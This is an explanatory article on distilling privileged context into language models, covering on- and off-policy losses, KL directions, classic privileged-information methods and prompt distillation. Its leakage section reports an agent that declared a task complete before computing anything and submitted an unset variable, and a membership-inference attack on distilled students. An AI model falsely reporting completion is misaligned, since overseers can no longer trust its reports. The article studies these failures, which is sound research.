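# Training a model without a document from a teacher that has it: distillation from privileged context

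## A teacher that sees more than its student

Distillation from privileged context trains a language model, the student, to behave more like another model, the teacher, which receives a piece of text that the student never sees. People then use the student without the text. Teacher and student are often the same network and differ only in their input.

Suppose a company's service manual for a pump lists a rated life of 4,000 hours for the main seal. A language model with the manual in its input can say how often to replace the seal. Without the manual, it guesses, perhaps plausibly. The goal is to train the model to answer the same way without the manual as with it. *GATES* (2026) does this with one model, which acts as tutor when its input holds a document and a question, and as student when its input holds only the question. In the pump example, the manual is the *privileged context* (many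 papers say "privileged information"), which is text or data that the teacher has during training and the student never has.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws a token according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. These probabilities form the *next-token distribution*. Where the answer should give the number of hours, the model with the manual puts almost all its probability on the right figure, while the model without it spreads its probability over several figures.

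*Distillation* trains a student to match a teacher's distributions. Ordinary fine-tuning supplies one correct token per position, whereas a distribution also includes the teacher's relative preferences among the alternatives (Song and Zheng, 2026, *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*). In *context distillation*, the student learns to behave without a given context the way a model behaves with it, whether that is the same model or another one.

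### Who writes the text

A next-token distribution depends on the text before it, so a distillation method has to specify whether the teacher or the student writes that text. In *off-policy* distillation, the teacher writes an answer using the privileged context, and the student learns to predict it. In *on-policy* distillation, the student samples a complete answer, called a *rollout*, from the question alone. The teacher then processes the same tokens with the privileged context placed before them, and its distribution at each position becomes the student's target. Because the rollout already exists, the teacher can score all positions in parallel, and only the student has to generate token by token.

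Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, set the two losses side by side. Write $x$ for the question, $c$ for the privileged context, $y$ for the response, $p_T$ and $p_S$ for the teacher's and student's distributions, and $D$ for a measure of the gap between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid c, x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{i} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big) \right]$$

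$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{i} D\big(p_T(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, p_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big) \right]$$

Only the source of $y$ changes. This matters because an off-policy student trains on text it would seldom have written. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but occur in positions a novice rarely reaches. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it is in a situation its training didn't cover and tends to make more mistakes. Song and Zheng cite a 2011 result from imitation learning in which, in the worst case, a small error rate $\epsilon$ per step can lead to a total error on the order of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps.

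On-policy scoring can also show where an answer went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero, because the ice melts. The student, a small Qwen3 model, treated the question as arithmetic. A much larger teacher, which had no privileged context in this case, heavily penalized the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. A drawback of on-policy scoring is that the teacher has to judge text it would not have written itself. Song and Zheng describe mathematical tests in which a fixed teacher continues the student's text less accurately as that text gets longer.

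### Forward and reverse KL

The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is an average of a log ratio, and it comes in two directions depending on whose probabilities do the averaging. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) defines forward KL as the average over the teacher's distribution and reverse KL as the average over the student's:

$$\text{forward} = \sum_v p_T(v) \ln \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse} = \sum_v p_S(v) \ln \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

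Take a position where only two tokens, A and B, are possible. The teacher gives each 0.5, and the student gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. In nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

$$\text{forward} = 0.5 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln \tfrac{0.5}{0.1} = -0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511$$

$$\text{reverse} = 0.9 \ln \tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \tfrac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

The large term in the forward sum comes from B, to which the student gives too little probability. If the student moves further, to 0.99 and 0.01, forward KL rises to 1.61 and reverse KL only to 0.64. As the student's probability for B approaches zero, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL levels off at 0.693. Reverse KL grows without limit when the teacher's probability for a token approaches zero but the student's does not. Forward KL therefore penalises the student for missing tokens the teacher might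 choose, and reverse KL penalises it for choosing tokens to which the teacher gives almost no probability. *E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) uses the standard names for these tendencies, "mode covering" and "mode seeking" respectively.

Both divergences are zero when the distributions match, so the choice of direction matters most when the student cannot match the teacher. A student usually cannot match a teacher that has privileged context, because the teacher's probabilities depend on text the student does not have. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that this leaves a part of the loss that no student can remove.

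*One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) derives that, under forward KL, each token's raw score moves in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. In the example, the push is 0.4 upwards for B and 0.4 downwards for A. Backpropagation then carries these pushes into the student's weights but not the teacher's.

### What a method has to choose

Every method involves a choice of what to put in the teacher's input, as well as who writes the text and which direction of the divergence to use. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) lists reference solutions, system prompts, lessons drawn from earlier attempts, records of actions without the reasoning behind them, source documents and written descriptions of skills. The teacher's input can differ very little from the student's. In an example from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie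 and colleagues, 2026), the student's prompt asks for the derivative of a polynomial at a point. The teacher's prompt adds a worked solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. That paper's method is called *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), a name that now also covers any on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model as the student but has privileged context.

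When teacher and student start as the same network, a method must also specify how the teacher's weights change during training. Zhao and colleagues keep the teacher frozen at the initial model, which they found made training more stable. Other groups let it follow the student slowly, as a moving average $\theta_T \leftarrow \rho\,\theta_T + (1-\rho)\,\theta_S$, where $\theta_T$ and $\theta_S$ are the teacher's and student's weights. With $\rho = 0.99$, each step mixes one per cent of the student into the teacher. Robert and Qader describe a trade-off in which a frozen teacher goes out of date as the student improves, while a teacher that copies the student at every step absorbs its mistakes. In the comparisons that Song and Zheng collect, a moving average worked better in some settings and a frozen teacher in others, and the settings differed in task and kind of context.

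The table lists these choices for four works. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary form of context distillation as background to its own method.

| Work | Teacher's extra input | Writer of the text | Divergence | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charakorn and colleagues, ordinary context distillation | Prompt or document | Teacher | Forward KL | Same model, original weights |
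| Zhao and colleagues | Worked solution | Student | Forward KL | Same model, original weights |
| Yu and colleagues, on-policy runs | Correct formulas or a short instruction | Student | Forward KL | Larger model |
| Thinking Machines Lab | None | Student | Reverse KL | Stronger model |

### Three aims that share one loss

People use this machinery for different ends, and what counts as success depends on the end.

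One aim is to train the student to follow a prompt's instructions without seeing them. A company may put the same instructions in front of every conversation, and the model has to process them each time. Charakorn and colleagues name safety and alignment prompts as prime candidates for distillation, since they otherwise have to stay in the input for as long as the model is in use.

To store a document, as in the pump case, the student has to retain particular facts and produce them when a question calls for them. Training on a single question would teach it little more than that answer, so the usual practice is to generate many questions about the document and distil the answers to all of them. Having a document's content in the weights can save a lot of memory. In a test by Charakorn and colleagues, answering from a 128,000-token text in the input took more than 12 gigabytes of additional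 memory, while a model with the content in its weights took less than 50 megabytes.

The third aim is better reasoning. Here the privileged context is the solution to a training problem. Zhao and colleagues give the teacher worked solutions in the hope that the student will solve *other* problems better. Memorising the solutions would not achieve this, whereas the student is supposed to memorise the pump manual. The loss function is the same in both cases, so a result for one aim is weak evidence about another.

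### Rewards and scores

For reasoning, the main alternative to distillation is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), the most common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same problem and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token is given its response's advantage. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Distillation is appealing largely because a teacher supplies a separate signal at every token, whatever the final answer.

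Studies of reasoning usually sample $k$ answers to each problem and report one or more of these scores:

- avg@k is the share of all the answers that are correct, averaged over the problems.
- maj@k is the share of problems on which the most frequent of the $k$ answers is correct.
- pass@k is the share of problems on which at least one of the $k$ answers is correct.

They can disagree sharply. Imagine a test of two problems with eight attempts at each. Model M solves one problem every time and the other never. Model N solves each problem four times in eight. Both have an avg@8 of 50%, but pass@8 is 50% for M and 100% for N. N's maj@8 depends on its mistakes: if its four wrong answers to a problem all differ, the right answer wins the vote, and if they are identical the vote is tied. Training can therefore raise avg@k while the model loses the ability to solve some problems at all, which is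 why Robert and Qader want pass@k reported alongside it. (The similar-looking pass^k, which Yu and colleagues use, rewards consistency instead. It is the chance that $k$ attempts are *all* correct, and for $k = 4$ a problem solved four times in eight contributes only 0.014.)

Small differences in these scores may not be meaningful. Many of the studies test on AIME, a mathematics competition with thirty questions, so one question is worth more than three points. Robert and Qader also report gaps of up to fifteen points between two random seeds.

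A higher score after training also doesn't show how much the privileged context contributed. Measuring this requires a *reference-free control*, which repeats the distillation with the privileged context removed from the teacher's input. Yu and colleagues ran one on a task of translating logic puzzles into formulas. Their small student had an avg@8 of 53.3 before training on one dataset. On-policy distillation from a larger teacher raised it to 66.0 when the teacher had the correct formulas and to 62.3 when it did not, so 9 of the 12.7 points gained did not require privileged context.

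### What "leakage" can mean

Papers on these methods often warn of leakage, and they use the word for at least three different problems.

The most visible is *reference to an unseen source*, where the student mentions a document or solution that is not in its input. Yang and colleagues give an example from a model trained with OPSD. Partway through a statistics problem, with no reference solution in its input, the model writes that "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation", and starts to re-examine its work.

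A student can also show *dependence on unseen context*, which means that it reasons as if it had the privileged content, whether or not it mentions that content. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, describe an agent, a model that acts by running code, working on a task about music recommendations. With a privileged instruction in its input, the agent fetched the recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the most frequent one. After on-policy self-distillation, and without the instruction, it still worked in two quick steps, but it queried playlists instead of recommendations, declared the task complete before computing anything, and submitted a variable that had never received a value. Searching its output for phrases such as "reference solution" would not detect these errors. Song and Zheng point out more generally that fewer surface references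 to the privileged content do not establish that the dependence has gone.

*Disclosure of training context* is a privacy problem in which the trained student's outputs or probabilities reveal what the teacher was shown. For example, a hospital might give a teacher confidential clinical annotations and release a student that received only the case descriptions. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaky Students* that an attacker can often tell from such a student whether a particular record was in the training set, even when the student's probability for the record's reference answer reveals almost nothing. The attacker already has the record and learns only that the institution used it, which is a narrower breach than recovering the annotation. A student can disclose membership even when its reasoning is sound and its text never mentions a source.

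## 2009 to 2022: privileged information in classifiers and robots

Robert and Qader trace on-policy self-distillation to *learning using privileged information*, a theory that Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist set out in *A new learning paradigm* (2009). The student models in that paper were classifiers. Over the next decade or so, other groups applied the idea to search rankings, simulated cars and agents in grid worlds. Many of these problems are small enough that researchers can work out exactly what the student learns, including when it learns the wrong thing.

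### SVM+: using the extra data to judge difficulty

The learner trains on triplets $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x$ is the ordinary input, $x^*$ the privileged data and $y$ the label. In a biopsy example from *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015), $x$ is the image, $x^*$ is a pathologist's written report on it, and $y$ is whether the tissue is cancerous. The trained classifier has to work from the image alone, because a surgeon can't wait for the report during an operation.

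Vapnik's method, SVM+, extends the *support vector machine* (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary chosen to leave a wide margin on either side. The SVM computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and predicts the label, $+1$ or $-1$, from its sign. In training, every example should satisfy $y(w \cdot x + b) \geq 1$. Where the classes overlap, some examples can't, and each gets a *slack* $\xi_i$ equal to its shortfall. If cancerous samples are labeled $+1$, one with a score of 0.3 has a slack of 0.7, and one with a score of −0.5, on the wrong side of the boundary, has a slack of 1.5.

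An SVM needs more training data when it uses slacks. If a boundary separates $n$ training examples perfectly, the theoretical bound on the error rate shrinks in proportion to $1/n$; otherwise, the margin of uncertainty around the training error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Vapnik and Izmailov illustrate the difference as needing 320 examples rather than 100,000. They guess that the rate is slower because an SVM with slacks has to estimate one additional number for every example, and they show that an oracle who supplied the correct slacks would restore the $1/n$ rate.

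No real teacher knows the slacks, so SVM+ computes them from the privileged data with a second linear function, $\xi_i = w^* \cdot x_i^* + b^*$. Training fits both functions together:

$$\min_{w,\,b,\,w^*,\,b^*} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|w^*\|^2 + C \sum_i \left(w^* \cdot x_i^* + b^*\right)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \geq 1 - (w^* \cdot x_i^* + b^*), \qquad w^* \cdot x_i^* + b^* \geq 0$$

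The constant $C$ sets the penalty on slack, and $\gamma$ keeps the slack function simple. Suppose the pathologist describes one sample as having a few abnormal cells of unclear origin. SVM+ can learn that reports of this kind go with large slacks, and then the boundary doesn't have to fit that sample. The report serves only to mark the sample as hard. The decision rule is still the sign of $w \cdot x + b$, so the final classifier is a function of $x$ only, as Garg (2013) points out in *Learning with nontrivial Teacher*, a set of notes from a lecture by Vapnik.

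The theoretical guarantee is weaker for a real teacher than for the oracle. Vapnik and Izmailov's bound for SVM+ includes a term that, in standard situations, shrinks at the slow rate. A well-chosen kind of privileged data can make this term shrink faster, but Vapnik and Izmailov call it a guess that a good teacher will find one.

The experimental results were similarly mixed. In his slides *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher*, Vapnik reports results for telling protein families apart by their amino-acid sequences, with the proteins' three-dimensional structures as privileged data. Across 77 comparisons, SVM+ cut the error rate by a factor of 2.5 or more in 22 and made no difference in 11. For one pair of families, the error fell from 43.3% to 6.7%. For another, it stayed at 16.9%, so SVM+ gained nothing from the structures, even though a classifier that could use them directly had an error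 of only 3.6%.

### Generalized distillation

SVM+ works only for one family of classifiers. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, replaced the slack function with an ordinary teacher. Distillation at the time usually meant compressing a large network into a small one with the same input. Their *generalized distillation* lets the inputs differ:

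1. Train a teacher $f_t$ to predict $y$ from the privileged data $x^*$.
2. Compute its soft labels $s_i = \sigma(f_t(x_i^*)/T)$, where $\sigma$ turns scores into probabilities and a higher temperature $T$ makes those probabilities more even.
3. Train a student $f_s$ on the ordinary input $x$ to match both the true labels and the soft ones.

With $H$ for cross-entropy, the student's objective is

$$f_s = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \Big[ (1-\lambda)\, H\big(y_i, \sigma(f(x_i))\big) + \lambda\, H\big(s_i, \sigma(f(x_i))\big) \Big]$$

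At $\lambda = 0$ the student ignores the teacher, and at $\lambda = 1$ it ignores the labels.

The method worked especially well in one simulation, where each example had 50 features but the label depended on only three, the same three for every example. The teacher received only those three. With 200 training examples, the teacher reached 98% accuracy, a student trained on the labels alone reached 89%, and a distilled student reached 97%. The distilled student had in effect learned from the teacher's soft labels which features to use, and the same features determine the label of every future example.

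Lopez-Paz and colleagues then drew a new set of three relevant features for each example. The teacher, which again received the right three, scored 96%. The student scored 55% without distillation and 56% with it. They point out that a linear student is the wrong kind of model for this task. But a more flexible student would face the same obstacle, because nothing in its input identifies which three features are relevant to each example.

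### When the privileged feature predicts too well

Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues found that a better-informed teacher can produce a worse student, in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (NeurIPS 2022). They studied product search, where the aim is to put the items a customer will buy near the top. A click on an item is an excellent predictor of a purchase, but it exists only after the site has displayed its ranking. Their teachers received the ordinary features as well as the privileged ones, and this mattered. On one public dataset, distilling from such a teacher made the student's ranking score 4.5% better than no distillation, while distilling from a teacher with only privileged features made it 15% worse.

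On data from Amazon's logs they compared three privileged features. The table gives ranking scores relative to a model trained without distillation.

| Teacher's privileged feature | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position on the results page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Click | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Added to cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |

The first row is a reference-free control, and it accounts for roughly a third of the students' gains. The best teacher, which was given data on what customers had put in their carts, produced the weakest of the three privileged students. But the students differ by less than one point in a hundred, and the Amazon results have no error ranges. In a more convincing controlled test, the researchers created an artificial privileged feature and varied how closely it tracked the label. As the correlation rose, the student's score first rose and then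 fell.

Their explanation is about variance. Take a linear model in which the label is the sum of a part that depends on the $d_x$ ordinary features, a part that depends on hidden features, and random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Ordinary regression on the visible features has to treat the hidden part as more noise. A teacher that sees some hidden features can account for their share, and its predictions give the student a cleaner target. But the teacher also has to estimate a coefficient for every feature it sees, and it has only $n$ labelled examples to do so. Write $V$ for the variance due to all the hidden features, $V_z$ for the share due to the $d_z$ features the teacher sees, and $m$ for the number of additional unlabelled examples. Apart from a small remainder, the expected squared error in the student's coefficients is

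$$\frac{d_x(\sigma^2 + V - V_z)}{n - d_x - d_z - 1} + \frac{d_x V_z}{n + m - d_x - 1}$$

In the paper's example, $d_x = 10$, $n = 30$, $m = 200$ and $\sigma = 15$, and the coefficients of the ten hidden features are the integers from 10 down to 1. The formula gives an error of about 321 with no privileged features, 212 when the teacher is given the six strongest, and 268 when it is given all ten. The error rises again because the last four features explain very little and each uses up some of the scarce labelled data.

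This doesn't fully explain the controlled test, which varied only the strength of a single privileged feature, because in the formula strengthening one feature can only help. Yang and colleagues argue less formally that a feature that tracks the label closely enough also tracks the label's noise, which the teacher passes on to the student. At the extreme, the feature equals the label, the teacher copies it, and the student is back to training on raw labels. Neither explanation applies directly to a language model that reads a document in its prompt, since nobody fits that teacher to a small labelled set.

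### Imitating an expert who sees more

In robotics the student's output is an action, and *imitation learning* trains it to match an expert's actions. *Learning by cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used a privileged expert as the teacher for a student that drove a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. The teacher received a bird's-eye map of the lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians around the car. The student received the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". Both models predicted points for the car to steer towards, and the student's loss was the distance between its points and the teacher's.

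Imitating the privileged teacher was of little use by itself. In a town and weather the student had not trained on, it completed 20% of routes after imitating the original driving recordings and 16% after imitating the map-reading teacher on the same recorded states. Success rose to 64% when the student drove during training and the teacher labelled the situations it got into. Training on recorded states gave 96% when the teacher showed what it would do under every possible command, instead of only the one in force, and combining the two methods gave 100%.

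The student could match its teacher because a camera image shows most of what matters on the map. It had to learn to recognize a red light, for example, but the light was visible in the image. In a later version of the simulator, on empty streets in the unfamiliar town, the student's success rate fell from 100% in familiar weather to 70% in new weather. The teacher, whose map does not change with the weather, stayed at 100%. So a student can fail to extract information that is present in its input when that input looks unfamiliar.

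Now suppose the student starts without the expert's information. A prize lies behind one of two doors, with equal probability. The expert can see through the doors and walks straight to the prize. The student can't, but a map on the wall shows where the prize is, and reading it takes only a moment. The expert has no reason to read the map, so no demonstration includes that action.

| First action | Open left | Open right | Read the map |
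|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, prize on the left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert, prize on the right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Student after perfect imitation | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Best policy for the student | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The imitating student wins half the time. It could win every time by reading the map first. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the teacher's policy and the one its student learns the *imitation gap*, and they prove a general result about it. Let $s$ be the full situation, $o$ the part the student observes, and $\pi_T(a \mid s)$ the teacher's probability for action $a$. Because the student can't tell apart situations that look the same, it has to use one distribution $q$ for all of them. Its average cross-entropy loss at $o$ is

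$$-\sum_s P(s \mid o) \sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s) \ln q(a) = -\sum_a \bar{\pi}(a \mid o) \ln q(a), \qquad \bar{\pi}(a \mid o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\, \pi_T(a \mid s)$$

A cross-entropy of this form is smallest when $q$ equals $\bar{\pi}$, so the student learns the teacher's average behavior across the situations the student can't distinguish. Forward KL is smallest at the same $q$, because it differs from cross-entropy only by a term the student can't affect. In 2026, researchers applied the same averaging to a language model's next token.

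A larger network or more demonstrations would not help the student at the doors, since it already matches the average perfectly. On-policy training helps only partly. If the student reads the map, the expert's next action is to open the correct door, so the student can learn how to use a map it has read. But the expert still never reads the map at the start, so the student does not learn to read it. The student falls short of the expert when the same input goes with different hidden contexts. The pump manual is different because it gives the same rated life every time the question comes up. The average is then just the manual's answer, which a student with enough capacity can memorise.

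Imitation can also do worse than ignoring the expert. In *Poisoned Doors*, a task from Weihs and colleagues, the first door gives 1 point but needs a long code that the agent would have to find by trial and error. One of the other doors gives 2 points, and the rest lose 2. The expert knows which door is good and opens it, but the imitator doesn't know, so it picks at random among the doors that need no code. With four doors, it loses two thirds of a point on average, while an agent that ignored the expert and learned the code would earn 1 point. In the experiments, imitation scored −0.59, and reinforcement learning alone scored 0 because the agent never found the code.

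Their remedy, ADVISOR, trains an auxiliary student purely by imitation. The main student imitates the teacher where the auxiliary student's actions match the teacher's, and learns from reward where they don't. A mismatch suggests that the teacher is probably relying on information hidden from the students. The weight on imitation is $e^{-\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the KL divergence between the teacher and the auxiliary student, and $\alpha$ is a constant. ADVISOR scored 1 on Poisoned Doors. It also did well on most of the other tasks, though plain reinforcement learning had a slightly higher success rate in one search for household objects (31.6% against 29.9%).

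### Guesses that turn into evidence

Averaging describes the student's first choice. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, studied what a sequence model then infers from that choice. In their version of the game, one box holds a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that, in those records, the expert opens each box half the time and the opened box always contains the prize.

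When the model plays without being told where the prize is, it picks box 1 at random. In the training data, choosing box 1 always meant the prize was there, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. Similarly, a student trained on answers written with the pump manual in view could guess a figure of 3,000 hours and then continue as though it had looked the figure up.

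The mistake lies in conditioning on an action that the model itself produced. Write $\theta$ for the prize's position, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what the model then observes. Either way of updating gives each possible position a weight in proportion to its probability:

$$\text{ordinary conditioning:} \quad P(o \mid a, \theta)\, P(a \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

$$\text{correct calculation:} \quad P(o \mid a, \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

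The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, chosen without access to $\theta$. The factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ drops out because a blind choice carries no information about where the prize is. The model can still learn about the prize's location from what happens next.

The damage from the extra factor depends on its strength relative to the feedback. Suppose the game repeats with the prize in the same place, the expert is right 99% of the time, and the player gets a report on the box's contents that is right 90% of the time. If the model picks the wrong box and is told "frog", the report favours the other box by 9 to 1. But the model also treats its own choice as 99 to 1 evidence for the wrong box, so the combined odds favour that box by 11 to 1. The model will probably choose it again, which adds another factor of 99 to 1 in its favour.

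*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy et al., 2022) describes this behaviour and names it *latching*. The learner had to find the right option among several from noisy feedback. In the settings where off-policy training failed, the learner picked an option at random and repeated it indefinitely. The off-policy learner could handle noisier feedback when the expert made more mistakes. This fits the arithmetic above. If the expert is right only 80% of the time, the model's own choice counts as 4 to 1 evidence, which the 9 to 1 report outweighs.

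On-policy training removed the problem, and the learner trained this way matched the expert. It had practised in situations where its own earlier choices were wrong but the expert's next action was still right, so it could learn to discount those choices and rely on the feedback. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) reports a related result for a padlock with a partly random code. A model trained on demonstrations by experts who always knew the code guessed the random digits and then behaved as if the lock had opened. Fine-tuning the model on its own attempts reduced this error.

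This kind of practice works only if the feedback depends on the hidden context. When Swamy and co-authors made the feedback pure noise, no algorithm could learn which option was right. A language model that answers a question about the pump in a single response is in much the same position, because nothing it writes produces feedback that depends on the manual. An agent that can run a search or test its code does get feedback, and may be able to use it to work out some of the information its teacher had.

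## 2021 to 2025: moving prompts and documents into model weights

The first privileged context that researchers distilled into language models was a fixed prompt. The problem of the two doors doesn't arise in this case, because every input goes with the same hidden text. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced the method, which they called "context distillation", in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Their prompt contained fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. A plain language model given this prompt acted like the assistant, but the prompt used up most of the 8,192 tokens that the models could process at a time.

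### A prompt that stays the same

Fine-tuning a model on the text of the prompt has a different effect from putting the prompt in its input. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its input expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't start its next text with 64. Context distillation aims at the behaviour of the model that has the list in its input. With $C$ for the prompt, $X$ for a stretch of ordinary text and $p_0$ for the original model, the loss is

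$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

This is forward KL, computed on text that neither the teacher nor the student generated. Half of the text was generic pretraining data, and half came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, formatted as conversations. The teacher was the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, and it processed each text with the prompt in front. For every token, the researchers stored the teacher's 50 highest log-probabilities and combined all other tokens into a 51st category. They then trained models of every size on these targets, so the smaller students had a much larger teacher.

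One test used about 200 pairs of responses that the researchers wrote to cover helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a few other qualities. The distilled models picked the better response about as often as the prompted models. Prompting and distillation reduced the toxicity of the largest models' text by similar amounts, as measured by an automated detector. People who chatted with the models preferred the prompted version to its distilled copy about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence of a small loss from distillation. Distillation beat fine-tuning on the prompt, but most of its advantage disappeared when the input at test time included two example conversations.

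Choi, Jo and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Injection*, distilled prompts into a model's weights to save computation. (Their title now usually refers to an attack that hides instructions in a model's input.) They used persona descriptions, database schemas and task instructions that were new to the model and had no training examples. To get inputs for distillation, they trained a generator on other prompts of the same type. Given a database schema, for instance, it learned to write questions a user might ask about that database. The teacher then received the new prompt and a generated input, while the student received only the generated input. The model needed 7.2 trillion arithmetic operations per response with a 512-token prompt in its input, and 0.7 trillion after distillation, regardless of the original prompt's length.

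They measured success as the share of the prompt's benefit that the student recovered:

$$\frac{\text{score after distillation} - \text{score without the prompt}}{\text{score with the prompt} - \text{score without the prompt}}$$

The share ranged from 8% to 98% across the classification tasks. Choi and colleagues attribute the low values to their input generator, which produced poor inputs for tasks whose inputs had several parts or complex sentences. On the task with the lowest share, training on the instruction text worked better than distillation.

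### Task inputs, two templates and an answer extractor

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, gave the method a more general form, in which the developer supplies four parts. In their experiment on addition, these were:

1. *Task inputs*: random sums of numbers with up to eight digits.
2. *Teacher template*: a prompt that contains the sum and has the teacher work it out step by step on a "scratch-pad" before answering.
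3. *Student template*: a prompt that contains the same sum and asks for the answer directly.
4. *Answer extractor*: a function that deletes the working from the teacher's output and keeps the final number.

Write $t_T$ and $t_S$ for the two templates, $f$ for the extractor and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of task inputs. Training keeps the teacher fixed and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid t_T(x))} \big[ \log p_S\big(f(y) \mid t_S(x)\big) \big]$$

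Snell and colleagues minimised the KL divergence at each token and saved memory by approximating each of the teacher's distributions with 100 samples.

For addition, Snell and colleagues used a teacher that was a small model fine-tuned on 500 worked sums. It got 93% of new sums right. The student's accuracy without any written working rose from 0% to 94.7%, while fine-tuning on the same 500 examples, first with the working and then without it, reached only 72%. Addition suits this method because the digits in the student's input determine the answer, so the student has all the information it needs and has to learn a faster way to compute the answer. The skill carried over only partly to other problems. When they repeated the experiment with a much larger model, its accuracy on direct addition improved from 1% to 17%, and on simple word problems from 17% to 30%.

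In another experiment, the teacher's template contained a task description and four examples, while the student received only the input. Averaged over ten tasks, the student's score on Rouge-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer, rose from 9.0 to 34.7, compared with the teacher's 43.4. The table lists this result with others from the two 2022 papers. The shares recovered are roughly comparable across rows, although the scores are not.

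| Work | Hidden context | Without it | After distillation | With it | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Database schema | 14.5 | 36.6 | 57.9 | 51% |
| Choi and colleagues | Instruction for working out what a pronoun refers to | 44.0 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 98% |
| Choi and colleagues | Instruction for judging whether one sentence implies another | 64.2 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 8% |
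| Snell and colleagues | Task description and four examples | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 | 75% |
| Snell and colleagues | Eight solved database questions | 0.3 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 99% |

Two of these rows use the same benchmark, Spider, where the model has to translate a question into a database query. Choi's student recovered half the benefit of a schema, and Snell's student recovered nearly all the benefit of eight solved examples. The models differ a lot in size, so this is a loose comparison, but the tasks also made different demands. Choi's student had to remember the names of tables and columns. Snell's student still had the schema in its input, and its score of 0.3 without examples suggests that it mainly needed to learn what form the answer should take. (Fine-tuning directly on the eight examples gave 18.9.)

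The choice of task inputs also affects which cues the student learns to use. Snell and colleagues trained a student to perform one of four tasks according to a number in its input, while only the teacher's input included the full instructions. They then reassigned the numbers and trained again. When each number appeared only with its own task's inputs, the student's choice of task depended mostly on the kind of text rather than the number. It performed a task with 68% accuracy when given the right number and 61% when given a wrong one. Mixing the inputs across numbers reduced the accuracy with a wrong number to 16%.

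### Safety prompts and written rules

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used context distillation on its chat models. The team put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They collected the model's responses, then fine-tuned it to give those responses without the added sentence. A more targeted version used a different template for each type of risk. For a request to argue that the moon landing was faked, the template included instructions to refute the misinformation, provide evidence and suggest other sources.

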